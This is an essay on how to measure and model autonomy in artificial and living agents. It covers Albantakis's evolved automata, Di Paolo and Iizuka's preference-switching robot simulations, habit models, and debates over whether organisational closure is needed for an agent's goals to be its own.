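In *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, Albantakis (2021) compared a range of measures on small networks of logic gates, each with at most four internal units besides its sensors and motors. The networks evolved by mutation and selection to guide a simulated agent along a winding path on which symbols marked the left and right turns. Albantakis ran 50 separate evolutions in each of three conditions. In the simplest, each symbol always meant the same turn. In the second, two symbols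 swapped meanings at random between trials, so the agent had to learn and remember their current meanings. The third used four symbols with random meanings. Each evolution yielded one agent. All 50 agents in the first condition completed every path, as did 31 in the second and 16 in the third, and Albantakis analysed these 97.

She calculated A using the agents' last four sensor readings as the environment's history. A was close to 0 bits in the simplest condition and about 1 bit in the other two, and it varied little among the agents in each condition. The bit probably records what the symbols mean in the current trial. None of the successful agents in the four-symbol condition used both of the sensors that distinguished the symbols, which may be why four symbols required no more memory than two.

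A therefore reflected what the task required and hardly depended on how each network was built. The causal version, for which Albantakis set the networks to all their possible states, varied considerably between agents that did the same task equally well. She concludes that two systems can behave alike and still differ widely in autonomy. But some of the variation may come from states that a network never enters while following a path, and it isn't obvious that those should count. She also estimated how far an agent's internal units, rather than its sensors, caused its movements. This estimate did not correlate with any of the other measures of autonomy, which suggests that they do not all measure the same thing.

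Albantakis also warns that A depends on how much history the calculation includes. The 1 bit originally came from the environment, when the agent found out what the symbols meant, and it might disappear if the calculation took in more than four past readings. This is to be expected because these networks contain no randomness. If they all start in the same state, a complete record of their sensor readings determines everything they do, and A must be zero. In a system that does contain randomness, she adds, a long enough history may leave A measuring only the system's own noise.

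The measure excludes randomness only until the agent stores it. A rover might toss a coin at dawn, store the result and use it as its goal all day. The result can be recovered from the rover's memory but not from the environment's history, so the agent's contribution is a full bit, however long that history is. A rover that tosses a fresh coin every minute scores zero, even though the first rover has no more reason for its goal than the second.

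Learning and evolution also let the environment shape the rule that an agent follows. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) calculates how much one learns about an environment from knowing that a given policy, or rule for choosing actions, is the best one there. The answer is n log m bits for n states and m actions, assuming that almost every environment has exactly one best policy and that each policy is equally informative. For example, a rover that chooses between two goals based on whether its battery is low or adequate and its charger is near or distant has four states and two options, so its best policy would carry 4 bits. The calculation measures how closely a well-adapted agent's rule may reflect its environment, but it does not test whether the agent is autonomous.

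Albantakis thinks memory should not be discounted altogether, because it frees a system from its immediate surroundings, but that it may make sense to leave it out when measuring particular aspects of autonomy. If the history began when the agent adopted its current goal, as the time span for joint dependence does, the evolved agent's 1 bit would count as its own for as long as the symbols kept their meaning. The rover would still get a bit from the coin toss at dawn, whichever history is chosen.

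## Robot models that generate their own goals

Albantakis's evolved networks worked in different ways, but they all had the same goal of reaching the end of a winding path. Di Paolo and Iizuka wanted an agent that could change its own goal. They describe two simulated agents, treating one that gives itself instructions as a warning and one that forms preferences as a better model, though not yet autonomous.

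Both agents come from evolutionary robotics. In this method, a program generates many candidate controllers, scores each on a task, and breeds the next generation from the best ones with random changes. The designer decides what counts as success but not how a robot achieves it. For example, a designer can reward any robot that keeps exploring indefinitely, instead of programming it to drive to a green light when its battery is low. The robots may then evolve some other way to stay charged.

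Di Paolo and Iizuka doubt that autonomous robots would emerge if artificial evolution simply ran for long enough, because it can get stuck on mediocre solutions. They cite work by Tuci, Quinn and Harvey on a robot that had to find a target it could not see from a distance. A light stood next to the target in half the cases and far from it in the other half, so a robot could learn from an early trial which case it was in. When the researchers rewarded only finding the target, robots evolved to ignore the light and follow a fixed strategy, such as always moving left, which worked half the time. Robots that learned from the light evolved only after the researchers had rewarded approaching it for a while. More sophisticated behaviour may therefore need more involvement from the designer, even when the aim is to make the robot depend less on its designer.

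### An agent that gives itself instructions

The self-instructing agent is based on a well-known experiment by Randall Beer. A simulated agent slides left and right along a line while shapes fall towards it, and it must catch circles and avoid diamonds. It sees with a fan of straight rays, each of which responds when a shape crosses it, and a small neural network turns these responses into movement. Each neuron in the network follows the equation

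τ dy/dt = −y + Σ wz + I

Here y is the neuron's internal state, τ determines how slowly that state changes, and I is any input from outside the network. Each z is the firing rate, between 0 and 1, of a neuron that feeds into this one, and w is the strength of that connection. Because the neurons feed back into one another, the agent's movement depends on the network's recent activity as well as on what is in view.

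Di Paolo and Iizuka made three changes. They made each ray detect only whether something was crossing it, which made the shapes harder to tell apart and encouraged the agent to move around for a better look. They added a neuron that could widen or narrow the fan of rays. They also gave the network an external signal, set to 0 when the agent should catch circles and 1 when it should catch diamonds. Control over the rays was important for evolving agents that could change their behaviour on instruction.

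At this stage the agent, like the commanded rover, was skilled but had a goal that somebody else chose. To generate the signal inside the agent, Di Paolo and Iizuka needed a circuit with a stable output that was either on or off and depended on both the agent's internal state and its circumstances. They used the oscillator that settles at a high or low value, depending on its phase, when a shape comes into view. They designed it by hand from two interconnected neurons that received input from the visual sensors, and connected its output where the external signal had entered the network.

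A rover could work similarly if its goal variable kept switching between recharging and exploring until the camera detected an object, and then stayed on one of the two. Its behaviour would look purposeful while the object stayed in view.

Di Paolo and Iizuka tested the agent by dropping circles repeatedly, then diamonds. It approached some of each shape and avoided others. This shows that its goal varied, but not why, because they did not report changing the phase of the oscillation and the arrival time of the shape separately. The case for joint dependence rests on the circuit's design, in which starting the oscillation half a cycle later or delaying the shape by half a cycle could reverse the signal. The agent and the environment contribute little more than the relative timing of these two events, so this is a minimal form of joint dependence.

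### The trouble with a goal module

Di Paolo and Iizuka say this agent shows how fragile it is to model autonomy as a function, meaning a job that some part of the system performs. The network could already catch either shape before they attached the oscillator, and they point out that the oscillator could just as well control the agent remotely from another room, like the rover's clock on its hilltop.

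They think the model would have the same fault even if a designer spread the job of choosing goals across the whole network, so that nobody could point to the part responsible. They conclude that autonomy concerns what a system is rather than what it does, and that an autonomous system's goals should result from how it is organised.

The example better supports a narrower conclusion, that this oscillator is poorly connected to the rest of the agent. Its phase has nothing to do with how well the agent is doing, unlike the two-factor rover's battery level. One such case does not show that every function for choosing goals would be equally detached.

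The remote-control test may also exclude agents that are autonomous. Suppose surgeons could move the part of a person's brain that registers hunger into the next room and link it to the rest by radio, without changing her behaviour. Few people would conclude that she had never controlled her own eating. Di Paolo and Iizuka could reply that brain tissue and body keep each other alive, whereas the oscillator and the shape-catching network do not. But this reply relies on a theory of living organisation, which the simulation does not test.

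### How the preference agent works

The neurologist Kurt Goldstein argued in 1934 that preferred ways of behaving originate neither purely in an organism's central processes nor purely in its periphery. In *Toward Spinozist Robotics*, Iizuka and Di Paolo (2007) set out to show that this view is at least coherent. They define a preference as the commitment with which an agent carries out a choice. An experimenter can measure this commitment by testing how well the choice survives disturbances. Iizuka and Di Paolo wanted an agent whose choice between two mutually exclusive options would be neither random nor permanent.

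Their agent is a simulated disc on two wheels, with a pair of sensors for each of two kinds of light, A and B. It can approach only one light at a time. Its controller has ten neurons of the kind described above. Four receive the sensor readings, two drive the wheels, and the other four are internal.

The design extends homeostatic adaptation, which Di Paolo introduced in 2000. Homeostasis means keeping a variable within limits, as the body does with its temperature. In Di Paolo's version, agents evolved to approach a light while keeping the firing rates of their neurons within set bounds. Whenever a neuron's rate went out of bounds, the connections into it changed until the rate returned. The idea comes from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. A machine of Ashby's kind differs from a thermostat because it rearranges itself when its usual behaviour fails to keep a variable within limits.

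Some of these agents could cope with disruptions they had never met during evolution. When Di Paolo inverted an agent's visual field, for example, it steered badly and its firing rates left their bounds. Its connections then changed until the rates were stable again. Because evolution had linked stable activity to approaching the light, the agent usually started approaching the light again too.

Iizuka and Di Paolo gave each internal neuron two stable regions instead of one. If neuron i feeds into neuron j, the strength of the connection changes according to

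Δw = η zᵢ p(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ and zⱼ are the firing rates of the two neurons, and η is a learning rate between 0 and 0.9. The function p depends only on the firing rate of the receiving neuron.

| Firing rate of the receiving neuron | What happens to its incoming connections |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 | They increase |
| 0.15 to 0.4 | No change |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | They decrease |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | They increase |
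| 0.6 to 0.85 | No change |
| 0.85 to 1 | They decrease |

A neuron that fires at 0.45 therefore receives less and less input until its rate falls below 0.4, while one that fires at 0.55 receives more and more until its rate rises above 0.6. Iizuka and Di Paolo assigned the lower region to light A and the upper region to light B for half of the internal neurons, and reversed this for the other half. The sensory and motor neurons each had a single region, because two regions might have biased how the agent sensed or moved.

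At this point nothing connected the regions to the lights except these labels. Evolution had to supply the connection. Each generation contained 60 agents, whose score on a trial was

(F_D + F_P) × F_H

F_D measures how much closer the agent got to the target light, and F_P is the proportion of the trial it spent near the light. F_H measures whether its neurons stayed in the right region. At each time step, each neuron scored 1 for firing in the region assigned to the target light, 0 for firing in the other light's region, and 0.5 for firing anywhere else. Because the formula multiplies by F_H, an agent that reached the light scored lower if its neurons strayed from the right region. An agent that went all the way to the light and spent 60 per cent of the trial beside it would score 1.44 with an F_H of 0.9, but 0.8 with an F_H of 0.5.

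Some trials had a single light. Others had both, with one flickering, and the agent scored only for approaching the steady one. The environment therefore determined the agent's goal during evolution, much as beacons determine the reflex rover's. Afterwards, Iizuka and Di Paolo made both lights steady, so nothing in the scene marked either as the right choice.

They then presented 100 pairs of lights, one pair at a time, at varying positions. The agent never wavered between two lights or avoided both. It went to B for about the first 25 presentations, then to A for about 35, and then switched again. The state of its neurons mostly stayed in the region that matched the light it was approaching.

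### Fast behaviour and slow reorganisation

Two processes in the preference agent run at different speeds. In the fast one, light reaches the sensors, the network drives the wheels, and the resulting movement changes what the sensors receive. In the slow one, connections change whenever firing rates leave their regions. The two processes limit each other because the connections determine which light the agent approaches, and approaching it produces the sensory input that either keeps the firing rates inside a region or pushes them out.

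This explains how a preference can last without being permanent. While the agent keeps approaching A and its neurons stay in A's regions, its connections do not change, so it responds to the next pair of lights in much the same way. Eventually, an arrangement of lights may push some neurons out of their regions. The connections then start to change, and the network may settle back into A's regions or into B's. Iizuka and Di Paolo compare this with Spinoza's doctrine that each thing strives to persevere in its being. They describe the agent as satisfied when its organisation stays the same and in tension when it is changing.

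A simpler design would give the network two attractors, one for each light. An attractor is a pattern of activity that a system returns to after a small disturbance. Iizuka and Di Paolo reject this design because the agent would change its preference only when a random disturbance was strong enough to push the network from one pattern to the other, which they do not regard as a proper change of intention. They want the agent's history of interactions to alter which patterns are stable.

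### What makes the agent switch

Iizuka and Di Paolo ran several tests on one evolved agent to find out whether its preference came from inside or outside.

| What they changed | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Stopped all changes to connections at the 20th or 50th presentation | Kept its current preference for the rest of the test |
| Swapped the lights early in an approach to A | Followed A to its new position |
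| Swapped the lights after about 350 time steps of the same approach | Went to B |
| Removed A during the approach and left B where it was | Usually did not approach B |
| Placed every new pair of lights in the same position relative to the agent | Switched 0.25 times per 100 presentations, compared with 1.16 normally |
| Left the lights in one place for an equally long period | Switched 0.039 times |

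The strongest evidence for an internal influence comes from removing A. The agent then did not go to B, even though evolution had explicitly rewarded agents for approaching a single light of either kind. To check whether B was too faint to detect, Iizuka and Di Paolo repeated the test with only A, placed where B had been. With the same light strength and starting state, the agent found A. Its preference for A was therefore strong enough to override behavior that evolution had selected for.

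The late swap shows an external influence. The approach normally took about 750 steps, and by step 350 the agent was so close to A's position that a light B suddenly placed there stimulated it very strongly. When the swap came around step 340, the outcome was mixed.

Neither influence seems to produce the switching on its own. When Iizuka and Di Paolo froze the connections, the agent stopped switching even though the lights kept appearing in new places. When they kept the lights in the same relative position, the connections could still change, but the number of switches fell by almost four fifths. They also cite an experiment by Ito and colleagues in which a humanoid robot changed how it handled a ball when a person moved the ball. Because the person triggered those changes, the experiment provides little evidence of what the robot might have done unprompted.

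These figures are in slight tension with the case against attractors. If most switches disappear once the lights stop moving around, then much of the switching in this agent, too, depends on chance variation. Iizuka and Di Paolo do not deny that random events can trigger a switch, but they argue that the agent's condition determines whether such an event has any effect. The earlier experiment in which they restarted the agent from four points in the series supports this. The lights' positions made little difference to its choice at the 20th and 50th presentations, but a large difference at the 25th and 95th.

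### Commitment and openness

Di Paolo and Iizuka call these two conditions commitment and openness, and they think everyday life alternates between them. Someone hammering in a nail ignores most distractions. Once she has finished or given up, she may not have a new goal right away, and for a while small events can influence what she does next. In their example, a person puts down the page he is reading and looks aimlessly around his desk. A car horn makes him look out of the window, and he sees that the garden needs work. He had been meaning to do that work, though not just then, and he goes out to do it.

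This is a good example of joint dependence. He probably would not have gone out at that moment without the horn, but he might have just glanced at the garden and picked up the page again if he had not had his earlier intention. He might not have noticed the horn if it had sounded while he was absorbed in reading.

The example also suggests why evolutionary robotics tends to produce agents that are always committed. Researchers vary a robot's starting position and internal state from trial to trial and select controllers that reach the target regardless. These controllers resist distraction but lack the instability that would let them move on. Di Paolo and Iizuka observe that evolved robots often hover around their targets long after reaching them.

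To track commitment over time, Iizuka and Di Paolo repeated the restart test at many points in the series of 100 presentations. Early on, the agent went to B from nearly all arrangements of the lights. Around the switch to A and for some time afterwards, about half the arrangements led to each light. Then the proportion that led to A rose. The agent's actual choices did not reveal these proportions, because it was already visiting A regularly when a different arrangement could still have sent it to B. A long run of identical choices is therefore weak evidence of commitment.

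These changes make it harder to score an agent's autonomy. If half of the arrangements lead to each light, the environment contributes 1 bit to the agent's goal. If 95 per cent lead to B, it contributes only 0.29 bits. A measure that requires large contributions from both the agent and the environment would therefore give the agent its lowest scores when it is most committed. But Di Paolo and Iizuka think that moving between commitment and openness brings this agent closer to autonomy. Permanent openness would not be an improvement, because a rover that reconsidered its goal at every new rock would seldom reach a charger.

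The agent still responds to its environment when it is committed, however. The swapping test took place at the 50th presentation, when the agent was strongly committed to A, and a late enough swap still sent it to B. So the agent's goal depends on both itself and its environment even in its committed periods, though the environment has to change more to affect that goal.

No single variable stores the preference agent's goal, and Iizuka and Di Paolo object to models that keep a preference in a module labelled "motivation". One can still apply the condition by treating the light the agent is disposed to approach as the goal signal's value. But finding that value requires restarting many times from the same state, which is easy in a simulation and usually impossible with an animal.

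### What one simulated agent can show

Di Paolo and Iizuka distinguish a model of autonomy from an instance of it, and they do not claim that either of their agents is autonomous. A model can be crude and even fail, as long as its failure exposes a mistake in somebody's assumptions.

On these terms, the preference agent is enough to show that an agent can keep and change goals without a dedicated part that selects them. It does not show how often such agents evolve, or whether animals form preferences in this way. Iizuka and Di Paolo say that agents with the right link between neural regions and behaviour were hard to obtain, and they analysed only one. The averages in the table come from repeated runs of that agent. The run they examined most closely contained four changes of preference, compared with an average of 1.16. However, the average counted a preference as sustained only after more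 than three successive visits to the same light.

The link between neural activity and behaviour was also imperfect. When the agent approached B, one or two of its internal neurons sometimes stayed in the region assigned to A. Iizuka and Di Paolo consider this minor because the other neurons still differed between the two behaviours, but only four neurons had two regions, so one or two is a quarter or half of them.

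The study also lacks important comparisons. Freezing the connections shows that this agent needed plasticity to switch, but an agent that evolved without plasticity might switch another way. Iizuka and Di Paolo planned to test networks that had stable regions but fixed connections, and networks with neither stable regions nor plasticity. They expected networks with neither to follow the environment and show little persistence, but could not easily predict what the others would do. Without these results, it is hard to know how much of the agent's behaviour depends on homeostatic adaptation.

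The researchers acknowledge the most serious limitation, which is that they chose the two regions, assigned each to a light, and kept them fixed for the agent's whole life. The agent therefore switches between goals that its designers provided, and they now influence it through the bounds on neural activity instead of through the goal signal. The researchers suggest that an agent's own history should form the regions. They also note that light matters to this agent only because evolution happened to link it to stable firing. Food, by contrast, keeps an animal's metabolism going. A rover's charger is closer to food in this respect, because it restores the power that the rover uses to drive.

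### Habits and later models

Wood and Di Paolo used the same mechanism in 2007 to model a well-known mistake that infants make. Babies between about seven and twelve months old who have found a toy in one place often search there again, even after watching someone hide it elsewhere. Jean Piaget thought they did not yet understand that objects continue to exist when out of sight. According to Iizuka and Di Paolo, a simulated agent with two stable regions reproduced both the pattern of errors and its disappearance with age. The mechanism therefore has some use beyond the task they designed it for, though the model shows only that a simpler explanation than Piaget's could work.

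Later researchers have mostly described this line of work in terms of habits. In *Towards modelling social habits* (2019), Bedia, Heras-Escribano and colleagues credit Di Paolo and Iizuka with agents that establish their own habits. They use Barandiaran's definition of a habit as a self-sustaining pattern of sensing and moving whose stability is coupled to that of the mechanisms that produce it. The preference agent fits this definition well, because approaching A helps preserve the connections that make it approach A. Bedia and colleagues want to extend such models to social habits.

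Egbert and Barandiaran built a model in 2014 that avoids assigning behaviours to regions in advance. It stores the combinations of sensor readings and motor activity that a robot passes through. When the robot comes close to a stored combination, the record pushes it to move as it did before, and each repetition strengthens the record. The record also draws the robot back towards its old path. Egbert and Barandiaran (2015), in *Corrigendum*, corrected the equation for this attraction, which in words and symbols is

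attraction = a − (a · v̂)v̂

Here a is the difference between the stored combination and the present one, and v̂ is the direction of the stored path. Subtracting the part of a that lies along v̂ leaves only the sideways part, so the robot returns to the path without being pulled forwards or backwards along it.

This partly answers the complaint about designers, since nobody specifies which habits the robot will form, although the designers still specify that repetition strengthens a habit. It is also less clear that the robot has goals. The preference agent would search for a light it could no longer detect, but a robot that keeps circling because it has circled before may not be trying to achieve anything.

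*[Re] Modeling habits as self-sustained patterns of sensorimotor behavior* (Gillard, Fix and Dutech, 2022) is a replication study of the habit model, published with its code. Woolford (2023) developed three more simulated models of self-maintaining habits in a doctoral thesis at the University of Auckland. No one seems to have published a similar replication of the Sussex agents, so the findings about commitment and switching still depend on the original simulations.

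Allostasis suggests another way to deal with the fixed regions. *[Social] Allostasis* (2025) contrasts homeostasis, understood as correcting errors around fixed set points, with allostasis, in which a system anticipates demands and uses information from its environment to adjust its own internal parameters. The preference agent adjusts its connections but never the bounds that determine when it does so. An allostatic version could move those bounds as conditions changed, but someone would still have to write the rule for moving them, unless that rule also developed from the agent's activity.

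Engineers have made progress with the kind of design that Di Paolo and Iizuka criticise. *Motivation dynamics for autonomous composition of navigation tasks* describes a physical robot that repeatedly travels between two goal locations. Valuation functions weigh external stimuli against the robot's internal state, and their values determine how the controllers for the two destinations combine. The design is closer to the two-factor rover than to the preference agent. For Di Paolo and Iizuka, such a robot would still have a function for selecting goals rather than an organisation that gives rise to them.

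It is unclear whether evolutionary robotics can model constitutive autonomy, in which a system produces and maintains itself. An evolved agent normally starts each trial with a body, sensors and a network that it did not build and does not maintain. Froese and Di Paolo (2008) therefore examined this question in *Can evolutionary robotics generate simulation models of autopoiesis?*

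## Whether joint dependence is enough for autonomy

If joint dependence were enough for autonomy, a robot would not have to build or maintain itself to be autonomous. A household heating system suggests that it is not enough. Solar panels heat a water tank, a valve lets hot water into the radiators, and a small computer works out what temperature the rooms should be:

target = 18 + (tank − 40)/10 − outdoor/10

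When the tank is at 60°C and it is 0°C outside, the target is 20°C. If the tank cools to 40°C and the weather stays the same, the target falls to 18°C because there is less hot water to spare. If the tank stays at 60°C and the temperature outside rises to 10°C, the target falls to 19°C. The system generates its own goal signal without instructions from anyone, and a change in either the tank or the weather alone can alter that signal.

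The heating system therefore meets the condition, yet few people would say that it governs itself. Making the condition stricter does not help much, because engineers could change the system to match. They could make the two influences interact, give the computer a record of last winter, or remove the buttons so that nobody could override it, and few people would say that the new system governs itself either.

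Perhaps autonomy also requires that the outcome affect the system itself. If the target temperature is far too low, the people in the house shiver, but the computer carries on as before. The two-factor rover has slightly more at stake, because it stops moving if it fails to recharge. A bacterium has more at stake still, because it falls apart if it fails to find food.

### Goals that keep the agent going

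Some theoretical biologists and philosophers develop this thought into an organisational view of autonomy. They hold that a goal is an agent's own when meeting it helps sustain the processes that make up the agent.

A living cell is a common, simple example of organisational closure. Kiverstein and Rietveld (2018) explain in *Reconceiving representation-hungry cognition* that the membrane keeps the cell's catalysts from drifting away, so the reactions inside can continue. Those reactions use nutrients from outside to renew the membrane. The cell is closed only in the sense that its membrane and reactions depend on each other, since it must keep taking in matter and energy.

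The arrangement is also precarious, because each process would run down without the others. Kiverstein and Rietveld argue that this gives a living system norms of its own, such as the need to keep blood sugar within a certain range. Things in its surroundings are good or bad for it depending on how they affect its ability to keep going. In their example, a patient takes gradually larger doses of a poisonous drug to treat a life-threatening illness. The patient's body adjusts, and a dose that would poison most people comes to help keep this patient alive. The drug's value to the patient therefore depends on the patient's body as well as on the molecule.

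Kiverstein and Rietveld call a thermostat heteronomous because its purposes come from its design, and they say the same of computational systems in general. They would call the heating system heteronomous too. It calculates its target instead of having someone set it with a dial, but the calculation serves the comfort of the people in the house.

Suppose, though, that the computer's circuit board cracks if the house gets too cold. Heating the house now helps to preserve the system, but it would be odd if this flaw made the system autonomous. The organisational view can explain why it doesn't. Warmth protects the board as a roof protects a statue, but nothing in the system makes or repairs circuit boards. The rover is a little more like a cell, because recharging replaces the energy it uses, but recharging doesn't repair its worn wheels.

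Alvaro Moreno, Matteo Mossio and others have developed the most detailed version of the organisational view, called autonomy theory. They define an agent as a system whose own organisation makes its behaviour possible and whose behaviour helps to maintain that organisation. A white blood cell chasing a bacterium, a plant bending towards the light and a rabbit looking for food all qualify. Moreno and Mossio describe closure in terms of constraints, which are structures that channel processes, as blood vessels channel the flow of blood. Each constraint in an organism survives because it contributes to a whole that maintains it.

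Joint dependence still matters in a closed system. Di Paolo argued in 2005 that a system that merely produced itself could survive in stable surroundings but could not adapt when conditions changed. Its only norm would be all-or-nothing, to continue or disintegrate. To adapt, it would also need to register how close it was to disintegrating and change what it did as a result. Autonomy theorists accept this and reserve the word "autonomous" for closed systems that can adapt. When such a system changes what it pursues because its reserves are low or its surroundings have become dangerous, it shows something very like joint dependence, and closure adds an account of what that dependence is for.

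### Is a cell the right standard?

The heating system can run for years untouched, reaches its targets and copes with frost, so it satisfies all three kinds of behavioural criteria that Froese and colleagues find in the literature. This supports their complaint that such criteria are too inclusive. They also quote a 1974 paper by Varela, Maturana and Uribe, who argued that machines are not autonomous, because their "realization and permanence as unities is not related to their operation".

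But Froese and colleagues do not want to make the living cell the only standard. In 1979 Varela separated autonomy from the physical self-production of cells. He still held that every autonomous system is organisationally closed, but no longer required its processes to make material parts, so a system could be autonomous without being alive. Froese and colleagues treat behavioural and constitutive autonomy as two dimensions, and tentatively suggest a scale of organisation that runs from negative feedback through homeostasis to self-production. The heating system would be near the bottom of that scale, which seems about right.

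Farnsworth argued in 2018 that autonomous agency requires both organisational closure and an embodied objective that provides a goal. Each can occur without the other:

| System | Does it sustain its own organisation? | Does it embody a goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Whirlpool | Yes | No |
| Heating system | No | Yes |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes |

A whirlpool keeps its form as long as water flows through it, but it has no set point. Farnsworth says something similar about a star, whose size reflects a balance between pressure and gravity. Unlike a thermostat, which stores its set point, the star has no part that stores a target size.

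How much this account excludes depends on what "closure" means. Farnsworth suspects that full self-production may be too strong a requirement, because nobody has found it outside living things. He relies instead on relational closure, in which a causal path connects every part of a system to every other part. But the heating system seems to have that. The temperature of the tank affects the target, the target affects the valve, and the valve affects how fast the tank cools. Farnsworth could reply that he means organisational closure, in which the interactions among the parts produce the form of the whole. No interaction between the tank and the valve assembled the heating system. This reply works, but it brings back much of the stronger requirement he hoped to relax.

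Farnsworth's way of grading autonomy also shows how much depends on closure. He counts the levels of control an agent exercises from within. The bacterium *E. coli* gets one level, because it inherited the information that guides its behaviour. A system that determines a set point for itself, in line with a higher goal, gets two. The heating system recalculates its set point all day, which looks more like the second level than anything *E. coli* does. If the bacterium is still the better candidate for autonomy, its advantage must lie in how it sustains itself.

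### Does self-maintenance create norms?

García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, agrees that organisms act for ends but denies that closure explains why. In his view, a process has an end only if it serves the good of some individual, which he calls the beneficiary. When a bacterium swims towards sugar, for example, the bacterium is the beneficiary. He argues that autonomy theorists show how processes keep one another going but take for granted that some individual benefits.

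He illustrates this with a set of chemicals in which molecule A helps to produce B, B helps to produce C, and C helps to produce A. The set makes more of itself, but the "set" that grows is only an abstraction, and the old molecules gain nothing from the production of new ones. Maturana and Varela had excluded such reactions from their theory because the reactions do not produce their own container. García-Valdecasas finds this exclusion somewhat arbitrary, since Varela also said that a system's organisation matters and its materials do not.

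This argument is too hasty, because a cell's membrane is part of its organisation, while a test tube would exist whatever happened inside it. If the chemicals produced their own container, they would form something like a very simple cell, and it would be less obvious that nothing benefited.

García-Valdecasas also distinguishes between being necessary for an effect and existing for its sake. Hearts are necessary for both circulation and heart attacks, but nobody thinks they exist for the sake of heart attacks. Autonomy theorists have a good answer, which is that circulation, unlike heart attacks, helps maintain the body that maintains the heart.

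The complaint about benefit is harder to answer. A candle flame helps sustain itself by melting and vaporising the wax that feeds it, but a draught that blows it out does not seem to wrong or harm it. Even if a process keeps something going, it does not follow that the thing ought to keep going or that continuing is good for it.

A defender of the organisational view may not need that much. Kiverstein and Rietveld use "norms" in a modest sense, to mean overall constraints on a system's behaviour that arise from its organisation. For a goal to be an agent's own in a similarly modest sense, some fact about the agent must make certain goals suit it better than others, whatever its designers or users want. The bacterium's need for food is such a fact. It is hard to find one about the heating system, since a target of 12 degrees would suit it as well as 20.

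García-Valdecasas prefers Terrence Deacon's theory of teleodynamics, which begins from the observation that self-organising processes tend to use up whatever drives them, as a flame uses up its wax. Deacon imagines a particle, called an autogen, that would avoid this. Inside it, molecules catalyse one another's production, and a by-product of the reactions assembles into a shell like that of a virus. The shell encloses the catalysts and halts the reactions before they exhaust their supplies. If something breaks the shell where there are fresh materials, the reactions start again and build a new one. Catalysis and shell formation therefore each support and restrain the other.

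He considers whether this account also assumes the benefit it is meant to explain. He replies that the system's target state is the physical configuration that preserves its capacity for self-repair and self-regulation, and that the self defined in this way is the beneficiary. But autonomy theorists could say much the same about closure. The autogen, which is still hypothetical, does differ from a flame in an important way, because it holds back its own reactions. That difference may help determine which kinds of organisation count as selves, but it doesn't show why a self's survival is good.

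### Gas leaks and panic attacks

The philosopher Justin Garson argues instead that organisational theories are too liberal about biological function. On these theories, a trait's function is, roughly, whatever it does that helps to keep the system going. Garson imagines a gas leak in a laboratory that knocks out any scientist who comes to seal it. The leak persists because of its effects, but knocking out scientists is not its function. Panic disorder also perpetuates itself, even though it is a disorder. Each attack can leave a person more nervous and so more likely to have another.

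Moreno, Mossio and their colleagues can answer both examples by distinguishing closure from a mere cycle. Billiard balls on a frictionless table would keep one another moving forever, but their collisions would not produce or repair any balls. Likewise, the leaking gas does not make more gas or maintain the hole in the pipe. The nerves and glands involved in a panic attack belong to a self-maintaining system, but that system is the whole person, and a false alarm does not help maintain her.

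Flames and whirlpools are harder cases. García-Valdecasas points out that Mossio and Leonardo Bich somewhat reluctantly accept that such structures may determine themselves. This would be a problem if closure were supposed to be enough for autonomy. It is less of a problem if autonomy requires both closure and joint dependence, because a flame has no goal signal and so fails the second requirement. The heating system is ruled out because it lacks closure.

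Another way to answer Garson is to treat autonomy theory as a model instead of a definition. The ecologist Richard Levins argued that a model cannot maximise generality, realism and precision all at once. Closure of constraints is deliberately general, like the ideal engine that Sadi Carnot used to study the efficiency of real ones. On this reading, the theory should be judged by how well it guides research, and if it is useful there, a strange case about a gas leak hardly matters. It has had some use in studies of how breast tissue forms. Researchers grew mammary cells in a three-dimensional mesh of fibres and described the cells, their nutrients and the mechanical forces between them as interacting constraints. They could then vary the constraints to find out what each contributed.

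This is a reasonable defence of the theory as biology, but it gives less support to the organisational view of goals. The claim that the heating system cannot have goals of its own assumes that closure is a requirement, which the system fails to meet. If closure is only a helpful idealisation, heating systems may still be autonomous, even though closure describes cells well and heating systems badly. To rule them out, the organisational view has to treat closure as a requirement and so risk counterexamples.

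### Goals that shorten a life

People often pursue goals that do nothing for their survival, and sometimes goals that threaten it. A prisoner may go on hunger strike for the right to vote. Pursuing this goal damages the processes that keep her alive, but she seems a clearer case of self-government than someone who eats whenever food is in front of him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes individual autonomy as the capacity to live by reasons and motives that one takes as one's own and that are not the product of manipulative or distorting external forces. The hunger striker fits this description well, and the description doesn't mention survival.

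Autonomy theorists recognise the problem but have not agreed on an answer. They could argue that every purposeful activity ultimately helps to sustain the agent. This is plausible for some activities that seem useless, such as play, which may teach an animal to hunt, but much less plausible for a hunger strike that ends in death.

A more promising answer is that a person maintains more than a metabolism. Barandiaran (2003), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Behaviour*, defines a behavioural form of autonomy that is "hierarchically decoupled from metabolic (constructive) processes". On this definition, an agent adjusts its interactions with its environment to keep certain essential variables within viable limits. Froese and Di Paolo describe a similar, later proposal by Barandiaran and Moreno. Metabolism builds and maintains the nervous system but interferes little with its local activity, so the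 nervous system can have a self-maintaining organisation of its own. Norms would then come from the need to keep that activity as a whole stable. The hunger striker might be preserving her convictions and way of life even though this harms her body.

Addiction is a problem for this answer. A smoker's habit also sustains itself, since each cigarette strengthens the craving for the next. If preserving any pattern in the nervous system were enough to make a goal one's own, addiction would be a clear case of autonomy. Barandiaran and Moreno can reply that behaviour must help to stabilise the whole web, not only one pattern within it. That is the right kind of reply, but it is hard to apply. A heavy smoker may have arranged his friendships, working day and idea of himself around cigarettes, so quitting could disrupt much more of the web than continuing to smoke.

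A safer claim is that self-maintenance makes something an agent that can have its own goals, even if some of those goals don't help maintain it. A hunger strike is powerful because the striker needs food to live. This weaker claim is consistent with the counterexample, but it no longer provides the original test, because it doesn't explain what makes the hunger striker's particular goal her own. Something else must explain that, perhaps her reasons for refusing food.

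### The case for the causal pattern

A functional view of autonomy holds that the right pattern of causes and effects is enough, regardless of what keeps the system in existence. Its supporters can agree that the heating system is not autonomous, but they would say this is because its pattern is too simple. The system cannot weigh several goals against one another, detect that a target is causing trouble, or change the way it sets its targets. On their view, a rich enough way of forming goals would make it autonomous, even if engineers still had to replace the pump.

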